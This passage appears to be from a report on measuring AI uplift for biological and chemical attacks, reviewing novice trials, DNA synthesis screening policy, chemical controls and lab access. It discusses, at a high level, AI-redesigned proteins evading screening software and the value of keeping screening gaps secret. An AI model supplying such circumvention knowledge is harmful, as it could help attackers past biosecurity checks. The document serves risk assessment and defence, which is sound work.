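| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Two unnamed models, 2023 | Whole attack plan | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 | One question per stage | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic | 8–10 per condition | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Acquisition plan | 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
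| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several 2025 models | Biology questions and computer tasks | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | Unnamed pre-release model | Most stages of an attack plan | No material uplift in chemistry or biology |

Better models probably explain some of the rise between 2024 and 2025, but they can't explain why Amazon, testing a more recent model, found so little benefit in biology when Zhang and colleagues had found so much. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. A single fact from a model can turn a wrong answer into a right one on a question with one right answer, but in an attack plan the same fact may only slightly improve one of about 30 scores. A model could therefore more than triple someone's accuracy on hard questions and hardly change the quality of their plan.

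The graders also followed different instructions. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step earned no marks for later steps in the same part of the task. Amazon told its experts to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. It also told them not to penalise brief notes if they were fairly sure the participant could have added the details with more time. This leniency removes the advantage that OpenAI suspected models gain from writing more, but it could hide real help from the model, because a novice may lack those details.

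Participants also differed in skill. Amazon left out trained people, arguing that they can already plan attacks and so would inflate the measured effect. This is mistaken, because a comparison between equally trained groups already accounts for what they know, and if trained people really need no help, including them will shrink the average effect. OpenAI's larger gain was among biologists, although they also had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse. An assessor therefore can't learn much from Amazon's result about a graduate student or a working scientist.

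Nobody carried out any of the plans, so every score is an expert's prediction. For the same biological plans, Amazon's panel of technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while its panel of operational experts put it at 19.6%, perhaps because they assumed the biology would work. Amazon used the lower figure, which is below its 4% threshold, but the average of the two would have been well above it. The 17-percentage-point gap between the panels is also larger than the 10-point gain that Amazon counts as material uplift. The technical experts are probably better judges of whether the biology would work, but no trial at a computer can show whether they are right.

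## Trials in the laboratory

In laboratory trials, researchers give beginners a bench, equipment and a goal, and measure what they produce. Only hands-on work can test tacit knowledge, because that knowledge shows in results such as whether cells survive or a measurement is accurate.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera shows how much a written protocol leaves out, using the example of pipetting (moving small, exact amounts of liquid). The result depends on the position of the tip, how fast the liquid is drawn and released, and even the humidity of the room. Students sometimes try more than 50 times before it works. Like Ouagrham-Gormley, Olvera thinks people learn such skills mainly by apprenticeship.

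Researchers use harmless proxy tasks for these trials, mainly because beginners make mistakes. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that the materials and anything a likely mistake could produce must be safe. A successful trial with a dangerous agent would also give participants practice in making it. Because a harmless task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one, researchers have to infer how well the results apply to the dangerous task.

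The task also has to be hard enough that most people can't finish it with only the internet. Otherwise, a model has little room to help, and the researchers will find no uplift even if the model is good.

### A pilot study at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had two attempts at a three-day task, making bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

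Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three of the four and two of the three. With groups this small, a first-attempt lead at least this large for the model group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups.

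The study's observations are more useful than its counts. In an early version, volunteers talked to a model that could see and hear, and it told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Text answers from o1 seemed to solve this, but they were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should describe how people use a model and not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. But these differences are a reason to recruit more people, and an assessor needs some idea of how large the effect is. A much larger trial has since shown that they were right to say researchers should look closely at where people go wrong.

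### Eight weeks with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were not representative of the general public.

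A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using models and then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

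Participants got safety training but no scientific instruction. They had to find a method, choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and producing a harmless virus that can't multiply on its own. The other two were a warm-up in pipetting and an exercise in measuring RNA. The organisers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody's work formed a complete process.

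| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which four people achieved with models and five without. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit and found no evidence of one on this measure (p = 0.759).

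Cell culture is the task where models most plausibly helped. The model group finished it about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, although its higher success rate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a difference significant at the 5% level. But Hong and colleagues compared four tasks this way without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this result is suggestive at best.

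The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. That count overstates the evidence because the leads are far from independent. Anyone who drops out of a task early is missing from all its later steps. Under a statistical model of people's progress, the probability that AI models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so the model group's lead in cell culture carried over. Of those eligible, about 26% succeeded with models and 21% without. Roughly half of the model group's advantage in virus production therefore came from having more people eligible to attempt it.

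### What the null result can exclude

So few people finished the core tasks that two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% range for the ratio of the model group's completion rate to the other group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting completion by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. In percentage points, the same counts are consistent with anything from a loss of about 10 to a gain of about 7.

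That range excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecaster had predicted in the survey by Parry and colleagues. It also excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's first AI scenario. That scenario involved a full influenza protocol, which is probably harder than these separate tasks, so it is unlikely that mid-2025 models would have produced such a gain there.

Models could still double the completion rate, for example from 6% to 12%. With about 76 people per group, a one-sided test like the one in this trial would detect that increase only about a third of the time. A two-sided test, which would also check whether models lowered completion, would detect it about a quarter of the time, and would need roughly 350 people per group to reach the customary 80%. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting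 a tripling.

An assessor who enters "no effect" in a chain calculation on the strength of this trial has therefore assumed something that it didn't show.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses the results on each task to sharpen the estimates for the others. They estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right, is 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

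Combining the tasks is a sensible response to small numbers, but an analysis chosen after the trial deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Applying the factor of 1.4 once for each core task would also be a mistake, because it would suggest that models nearly triple the chance of finishing all three. In the same statistical model, the estimated ratio for the core sequence is only 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

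The trial shows why assessors can't just multiply average success rates. Active Site describes the chance of finishing the core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Everyone who produced the virus had already passed cell culture, so if success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, multiplying the rates for those two tasks would give the share of people who finished all the core tasks. That calculation gives 2.8% with models and 2.2% without, but the actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, because people who could do one hard task were much more likely to manage the other.

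### The task that models were supposed to help with

Hong and colleagues based the trial's size on pilot work, which suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks.

| Task | Expected with models | Expected with internet only | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58% | 53% | 5 points | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 85.5% | 58.5% | 27 points | −3 points |
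| Virus production | 63% | 42% | 21 points | 6 points |

The researchers expected the models to help least with cell culture and most with cloning, but the opposite happened. They write that far more people than anticipated succeeded at cell culture without models, but they had planned for 53%, very close to the actual 55%. They seriously misjudged cloning instead, where the internet group succeeded less than a third as often as they had assumed.

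The expectation was reasonable because cloning starts with comparing DNA sequences and choosing materials, which is done on a computer before any bench work. But the models often got the sequences and materials wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

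### How much of the failure was bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. They concentrated on the choices that participants with access to models had to make before starting the physical part of the cloning task.

The original data made poor hands-on technique look like a more common cause of failure than it was. In the model group, 60 of the 77 people requested materials for the task, 56 of them appeared to have asked for the right ones, and only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, and their notebooks show that they then used the wrong ones. On the recount, 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method.

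Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a choice that couldn't have worked at any skill level. If only the other 29 participants, including the 12 who succeeded, had a real chance, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the original 21% (12 of 56).

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task. That is 32% of the model group, twice the actual figure and well above the internet group's 18%. This estimate is optimistic because people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway.

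Bad advice also can't be the whole explanation. Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 17 still failed, whether through lack of skill, lack of time or something else. The internet group did about as well at cloning without advice from models, so the advice may have been no worse than what people could find for themselves.

Wrong advice does the most harm to someone who can't recognise it. An experienced biologist might have spotted these mistakes at once, so the same model could have helped a trained person but not a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why high benchmark scores did not lead to more help for novices.

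Another reason may be that participants used the models poorly. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but some hardly used the models at all, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

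Heavier users did no better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This is weak evidence, since people who get stuck probably ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

### What happened to tacit knowledge

The trial's results don't fully support either side of the argument about tacit knowledge. About 80% of participants passed the pipetting test at some point in the eight weeks, though so many failed at first that on the second day the organisers relaxed the condition for moving on to the other tasks. More than half of those with only the internet also kept their cells alive and growing to the required standard. Hardly anyone should have succeeded at pipetting or cell culture if people could learn laboratory skills only from a teacher, as the stronger version of the apprenticeship view implies.

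Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone's hands on video seems to replace part of an apprenticeship. This lowers an assessor's estimate of the barrier but doesn't raise the estimate of a model's uplift, because anyone with a search engine can already find the videos.

If models can put most of this knowledge into words, as Brent and McKelvey claim, we would expect a clearer gain than the trial found. A weaker form of their argument survives, since many people failed because the advice they got was wrong, and nobody has shown whether correct advice would have helped them.

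The trial also did not test the harder part of the apprenticeship view, Ouagrham-Gormley's concern that skill does not transfer when the water, the equipment or the organism changes. Participants worked in one well-run laboratory with good materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into a single process. Active Site notes that its virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza.

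### Old models and a short trial

Participants did not show the large gain that almost everyone had predicted, which supports the view that the barrier held. But the models date from mid-2025 and participants had only eight weeks, which are reasons to doubt that view.

The age of the models is the stronger objection. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39, and much better models have come out since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the cloning task, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the older models did. Both improvements should help beginners most, since beginners write the worst prompts and are least able to notice errors. But these findings are about the models' advice, which people would still have to carry out in the laboratory.

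There doesn't seem to be any published laboratory trial with models from 2026. UK AISI's December 2025 report claims that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues count that work among the hands-on studies that were very small, short or both, which may be enough to explain why the claim sounds so much more positive than their own result.

Recent benchmarks suggest that models still have trouble with laboratory judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the real records of 20 research decisions and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge, so a user who knows what to ask might get much more help from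 them.

Chemistry has no laboratory trial of this kind, so this section uses a benchmark instead. In *LabOPBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 lost marks on 83 of 100 questions about organic synthesis, GPT-5.5 on 89 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94. Two experts reviewed these 266 answers and labelled an error in only 159, so some of the lost marks may reflect incomplete answers or strict scoring.

Trained researchers also seem to get less help from AI with lab experiments than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT with this finding. This is only limited evidence about novices following an established method, which requires less judgment than research does. It is a reason to doubt that better models have removed the barrier, though they may have lowered it since 2025.

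The trial's short length is harder to interpret, because a longer trial could find either more uplift or less. Participants had at most 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined attacker could take much longer. More time would probably raise success in both groups. If models mainly make people faster, as the cell culture result suggests, the internet group might catch up and the uplift would shrink. The uplift would grow if models mainly get people past points where they would otherwise give up.

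The trial is good evidence that models in mid-2025 did not make novices much more capable in a laboratory, but poor evidence about models in late 2026. Someone assessing a current model could reasonably use the trial's internet-only results as the baseline, since those don't depend on the model, and allow for a larger uplift than Hong and colleagues measured.

### Keeping up with new models

Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, discusses this problem in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He suggests running laboratory trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each release.

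This works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. It fails for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Righetti also wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose running a few large trials, finding exactly where models help or mislead people, and turning those moments into tests for every new model. The cloning task is an obvious place to start, because the transcripts already show which questions the models got wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in reading raw laboratory data, partly because existing benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

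The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and a broader biology benchmark $2.9 million, so he thinks skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money.

He also points out that it covered only one kind of actor. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists, who might benefit from a model well before novices do. If they do, waiting for novices to succeed would delay the warning. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are scarce and differ widely in what they already know. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order, and compare that expert's two results.

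The trial also left out the work of finding premises, equipment and materials, because the organisers provided a stocked laboratory.

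## Materials, suppliers and facilities

An attacker would have to obtain the materials, equipment and premises that Active Site gave its participants, and some sellers would ask questions. Harvard's Belfer Center still counts laboratories, specialised equipment and suppliers of synthetic DNA among the barriers to misuse. A model's advice can affect only some parts of these barriers.

### Which parts advice can affect

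| Part of the barrier | What advice might change | What advice can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled materials | Understanding of what a method requires | Licences, and a supplier's decision to sell |
| Equipment | Skill in using it | Possession of it |
| Facilities | Planning of the work | Entry to the building, and colleagues who may notice |
| Money | How much failed attempts waste | The actor's funds |
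| Checks on customers | What customers say about themselves | What the supplier confirms independently |

The table suggests why NIST expects models to help more with protocols than with equipment. A model can write a protocol, but the right-hand column lists objects and other people's decisions. Anthropic's trial of acquisition planning concerns the middle column, because the novices in it only wrote plans.

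Technical advice can reduce the money a person needs. Suppose each attempt at an experiment uses $2,000 of supplies and succeeds one time in ten. A person needs ten attempts on average, which cost $20,000. If a model's advice raises the success rate to one in five, the average cost falls to $10,000, even though the supplies are no cheaper. An assessor could count this help twice, once as technical advice and once as a lower cost.

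The other parts depend heavily on who the actor is. The contrast between the 2001 anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme suggests that money can't always replace legitimate access, and a model can't provide that access either.

Supply controls also prevent more harm as models improve. In the invented chain used earlier, tighter checks by suppliers prevent 4.5 successes per 1,000 attempts without the model and 13.5 with it.

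### How synthesis screening works

Synthetic DNA gets more attention from biosecurity specialists than other supplies because an order for it is unusually informative. The customer sends a company a sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, explains that the order shows both what someone wants and who wants it. By contrast, an order for an incubator reveals very little about the buyer's purpose.

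ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* outlines how synthesis screening works. The provider compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. The US health department's guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, also asks providers to keep records of any transfer of a "sequence of concern". It extends the checks to makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

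The customer check is necessary because nearly every suspicious-looking order is innocent. If one order in a million is malicious and the sequence check wrongly flags one harmless order in a thousand, then out of a million orders it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones along with the malicious one. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so the provider has to check who the customer is to distinguish a researcher from an attacker.

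Screening also applies to AI-generated designs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that a model can write a new sequence, but someone still has to make and test the molecule to find out whether it does anything. ChinaTalk calls synthesis providers one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to do something in biology and being able to do it.

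A chokepoint isn't a complete defence. Wormuth, head of the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), wants screening to be one of several layers. Another would be managed access, which limits who can use the riskiest tools and data.

### The US policy of 5 November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must refuse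 any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

NIST will do most of the technical work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the software and the suppliers, who until now have largely vouched for themselves.

A university or other institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy puts these duties on suppliers and their customers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not necessarily put any on developers of AI models.

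The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much so quickly (reported in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NTI reports that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", which supports his doubt.

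The policy's largest limit is that it places no duty on privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, which called for the new policy, aimed to extend screening to that research. The policy only says that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages" screening of all orders.

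The policy also applies only in the United States. ChinaTalk says China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and argues that American rules alone would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

For most of the actors in NIST's profiles, the effect of the policy depends on whether suppliers treat all customers alike. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told *Science* that he hopes the policy will push companies to do this, which would make things harder for skilled people working alone. Companies that sell to both universities and private buyers seem likely to do it, because running two systems is a nuisance. But companies that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, as NTI says.

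The lower risk estimate from the expert survey by Williams and colleagues assumed that providers were legally required to screen. The November policy is only a condition on federal grants, so an assessor can't use that estimate as if its conditions now held.

### What happened to the October 2026 deadline

The new policy replaces the 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That framework also relied on federal funding and had two stages. The first, planned for 26 April 2025, required providers to screen for listed agents and to verify customers whose orders were flagged. The second, planned for 13 October 2026, would have extended screening to sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a listed agent.

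The executive order, issued nine days after the first date, gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. OSTP missed that deadline by 15 months. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the office to ask whether a replacement existed, because nobody outside it seemed to know. He asked for an answer by 17 July (Ossoff, 2026).

The October date nevertheless remained in place. On 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in the legal news service Law360 that the standard would change on the 13th from what a sequence resembles to what it does, and that the guidance companies needed to comply had not appeared. ChinaTalk, by contrast, said the administration had already scrapped the old framework. The White House published the replacement 23 days after the planned date.

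The October 2026 start date for function-based screening belonged to the old framework and isn't a deadline under the new one. When providers have to meet a broader standard now depends on NIST's definitions and the new timetable. An assessor who relied on the official schedule in September 2026 would have given a start date that soon no longer applied.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Congress could make screening mandatory for all gene synthesis providers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would give NIST a place to test biosecurity tools. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197,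 and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

Both bills were still pending in mid-November 2026. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The bills have unusually broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a call by scientists, national security experts and former White House officials for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, and ChinaTalk lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the call's supporters. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that others would have to run, but this doesn't make their argument wrong. Major US synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation covering the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping screening.

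The UK government published screening guidance in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it becomes law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) also discusses measures in New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them.

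Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known synthesis providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. True coverage is probably higher than this suggests, because some providers may screen without announcing it, and a count of companies gives a tiny firm the same weight as one that fills a large share of the world's orders.

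### Does screening catch what it should?

Requiring providers to screen orders doesn't mean the screening works. In a 2023 test, Esvelt's group at MIT found that most of the providers it tried filled orders that screening should have stopped. The test predates both US policies, so it is a poor guide to current practice, but it is a good reason not to assume that a provider with a screening policy will catch a dangerous order.

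EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, recommends that outside assessors start with the sequence check, because existing definitions of a sequence of concern are good enough to test against. Several organisations were preparing to run such assessments with test data from NIST. Measuring how well a provider screens its customers is harder, and EBRC wants the government to support work on standards for that too. Early pass rates may therefore cover only the sequence check and leave out customer screening.

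AI design tools can weaken the sequence check. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators reported in *Science* that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. After they worked with the software's makers on a fix, the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work. The team worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

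The study matters for the method because it is an exception to NIST's general expectation. In it, AI made an operational barrier easier to pass by changing the design rather than by giving logistical advice. The customer check was unaffected, which is a good argument for keeping both barriers.

The repair is also unlikely to last. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that screening against lists will probably miss AI-generated agents over time, and recommends screening software that itself uses AI. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) are among the strongest supporters of screening, and their organisation, the non-profit Sentinel Bio, runs a programme to promote it. Yet they write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances over the previous six months had forced them to change their strategy, and that screening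 could one day prove less robust than they had hoped.

### Why people keep the gaps secret

Monrad and colleagues set four goals for 2030. More than 80% of providers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. The fourth goal, which they call "strategic ambiguity", is that a malicious buyer can't easily find out which providers might let an order through.

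A rough calculation shows how much this last goal adds. If 80% of providers screen orders and 90% of those do it well, 72% of providers would stop a dangerous order. A buyer who can't tell which providers are weak has a 28% chance of choosing one, and a provider that stops the order may report the buyer to the police. A published list of weak providers would raise the chance of choosing one to nearly 100%, even if no provider's screening got worse.

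For this reason, responsible auditors publish overall results and give the details only to the providers concerned and the authorities. The Microsoft team told toolmakers about the problem long before publishing, and placed its most sensitive data with an outside body that vets each request for access.

Keeping the gaps secret prevents the public from checking whether anyone has fixed them, and puts less pressure on providers with poor screening to improve. NIST's new role could help. If it reports what share of suppliers pass its tests without naming those that fail, assessors will have a number for the chain calculation and attackers will learn little. Secrecy also protects less if an AI model can find weaknesses that auditors have kept quiet, so an assessor shouldn't treat that protection as permanent.

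### Controls on chemicals

The main international rules for chemicals come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that now has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons altogether and sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and close precursors with little or no peaceful use.
- Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals and precursors that industry uses in limited amounts.
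- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that could also serve as weapons or ingredients.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare relevant sites and trade, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the sites. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals. The treaty also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears in a schedule, so a new agent designed with AI would be illegal. The schedules are less useful against such an agent because they help suppliers recognise only the chemicals they list.

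The OPCW mostly monitors states and industry, so a small group is more likely to face national controls, including export licences and limits on sales to the public. More than 40 governments coordinate their export licensing through the Australia Group. Limits on sales include EU rules on ingredients for explosives, which restrict what private individuals can buy and require sellers to report suspicious transactions.

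A chemical order usually reveals less about what the buyer intends to make than a DNA order does. A long DNA sequence points to a particular organism or protein, while many chemical weapons precursors also go into ordinary products such as plastics or pesticides. Chemical suppliers must rely more on who the customer is and whether the amount makes sense for their business, so a good record in DNA screening isn't evidence that chemical controls work equally well.

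The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on AI in 2025. Its advice could help assessors decide which controls to worry about. To quantify the barrier, they would also need tests of chemical suppliers like those done on DNA providers.

### Access to a laboratory

Someone who obtains the materials still needs a place to use them. A university laboratory has equipment and stocks that an outsider would struggle to assemble, but it also has colleagues, locked rooms and safety staff.

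The Congressional Research Service says that no single US federal law covers biosafety and biosecurity, and that the only enforceable penalties come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which applies only to listed agents and toxins. Outside that program, laboratories follow a mixture of guidance, funding conditions and their own rules.

Those funding conditions became stricter in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a policy that bars federal funding for research likely to make biological agents dangerously more harmful. Institutions must review all their life sciences research against the policy's criteria, name a responsible official and train researchers every year. They must also monitor some research without federal funding.

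This policy should help against reckless research, but probably less against a malicious insider. Reviewers look at the work scientists propose, and someone planning an attack wouldn't propose it. Annual training might make colleagues more likely to notice something odd, which is useful but hard to quantify.

Outside laboratory services could change the need for a facility more than any model's advice could. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on contract research companies and automated laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers. Where people can buy laboratory work, this barrier depends partly on how carefully the company vets its customers.

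### Why an assessor must date this barrier

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe US screening since 2002 as a series of reactions by government and industry. The official position has changed repeatedly:

| Date | US position on synthesis screening |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Scientists make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and private efforts against misuse begin |
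| 2010 | First government guidance, voluntary |
| April 2024 | OSTP framework ties screening to federal funding |
| May 2025 | Executive order tells OSTP to revise or replace it |
| 5 November 2026 | New policy replaces it |
| October 2027 | New policy due to take full effect |

None of these changes depended on the release of a particular AI model. If an assessor tests a model in 2025 and again in 2028 and finds the same technical uplift, the marginal risk could still be quite different because the chance of getting the materials has changed.

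Rules take time to affect anyone, so an assessor needs more than the date of an announcement. Suppose an assessor thinks the November policy will cut some actor's chance of getting the materials from 0.2 to 0.1, but only on the last day of the phase-in. The average chance over the year after the announcement is then about 0.19, so the policy hardly affects that year's risk. If suppliers adapt early, the average will be lower. An assessor should therefore give separate estimates for the periods before and after a rule takes effect, and say what evidence shows that suppliers are following it.

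Legal barriers can also lapse or change. The US programme that set security standards for sites holding dangerous chemicals lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. A future president could rewrite the November policy, which calls for a review at least every four years.

An assessment that cites an old case should give its date, because controls on materials may have changed since. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and Japan passed a law specifically against sarin only after the subway attack. The cult's success in getting materials is therefore weak evidence about how hard they would be to get now.

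A developer can't tighten the safeguards on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it can't compensate that way if supply controls weaken. An assessor therefore has to consider the weakest supply controls likely during the years people will use the model, even if the controls are good when it is released.

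## Time needed for an attempt

Time is a barrier even for someone who has the materials and a place to work. A long project costs more in rent, supplies and lost wages. Each extra month gives neighbours, suppliers or the police another chance to notice something. The actor also has to stay motivated through repeated failures, perhaps for years. The Soviet virologists at Vector needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers and a state budget.

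An assessor has to state the time period that each probability in the chain covers. A "10% chance of success" could mean per attempt, per year or before the actor gives up, and these can be very different risks.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an actor has a 10% chance of success at each attempt, and an attempt takes two months. The actor can make six attempts in a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If a model halves the time per attempt, the actor can make twelve attempts in a year, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, with no gain in skill. To get the same result by improving skill alone, the model would have to raise the chance per attempt from 10% to 19%.

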